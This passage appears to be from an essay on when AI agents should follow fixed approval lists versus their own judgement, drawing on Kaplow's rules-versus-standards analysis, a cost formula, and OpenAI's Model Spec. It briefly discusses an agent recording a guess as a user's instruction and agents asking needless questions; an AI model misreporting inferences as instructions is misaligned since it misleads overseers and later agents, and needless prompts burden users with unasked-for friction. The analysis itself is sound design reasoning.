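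A fixed list works badly here because "ask before deleting" doesn't define what counts as a yes. The developer could accept only an answer that names the action, such as a click on a button marked "permanently delete 200 folders". The agent should also record that it inferred "archive" from the employee's reply. Otherwise, the next agent to read the record could mistake a guess for her instruction. The current Model Spec tells GPT to keep what a user said separate from what the model concluded.

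### When a fixed list beats judgement

Lawmakers also choose between fixed lists and case-by-case judgement. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of the choice, distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out the details. Lawmakers settle the details of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone drives, while a court settles those of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but drivers and courts can then apply it more easily than a standard, so rules tend to be better for situations that come up often.

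The same reasoning applies to each item on an agent's list. Let *w* be the cost of writing and maintaining the item. Let *s* be the average saving per decision when the agent follows the item instead of using its own judgement, and let *m* be the average loss because the item fits some cases badly, for example by causing needless prompts about temporary files. Over *n* decisions, the item is worth having when

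n × (s − m) > w

If an item costs $600 to write, saves 50 cents per decision and loses 30 cents through poor fit, it pays for itself after 3,000 decisions. A firm whose agent pays 1,000 invoices a day recovers the $600 in three days, while a firm that closes two offices a year would need 1,500 years. If the poor fit costs more than the item saves, the item loses money however often the situation comes up.

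Kaplow also argues that a rule need not be cruder than a standard. A developer can exempt temporary files that the agent created, and keep adding exceptions as long as each is worth the effort. Agents can probably use much longer lists of exceptions than people can, because they read hundreds of items in seconds, though they may still overlook one.

OpenAI gives related reasons for writing rules even for very capable models. A model rarely knows a user's whole situation, and specific guidance makes its behaviour easier to predict. Written rules also give the public something definite to dispute. OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause bigger problems as models grow more capable and more widely used, but it doesn't think explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters.

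Courts gradually clarify a legal standard, because each decision guides later ones. Agents don't build up precedents this way, since nobody reviews most of their decisions, so a firm has to collect its agents' mistakes and needless questions and use them to revise the list.

A fixed list works very well for OpenAI's example of changed bank details. Firms pay bills constantly, software can detect a new account number, and the money may be impossible to recover. The agent's own doubt is a poor guide because a fraudster will try to make the invoice look normal. Judgement works better for the letter in folder 160, because nobody can list every document that should make an agent stop. People can also get round a list once they know what is on it. If approval starts at $100, a supplier can split a $400 order into five invoices of $80. A firm should treat its list as a minimum and leave out the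 words "and before no other".
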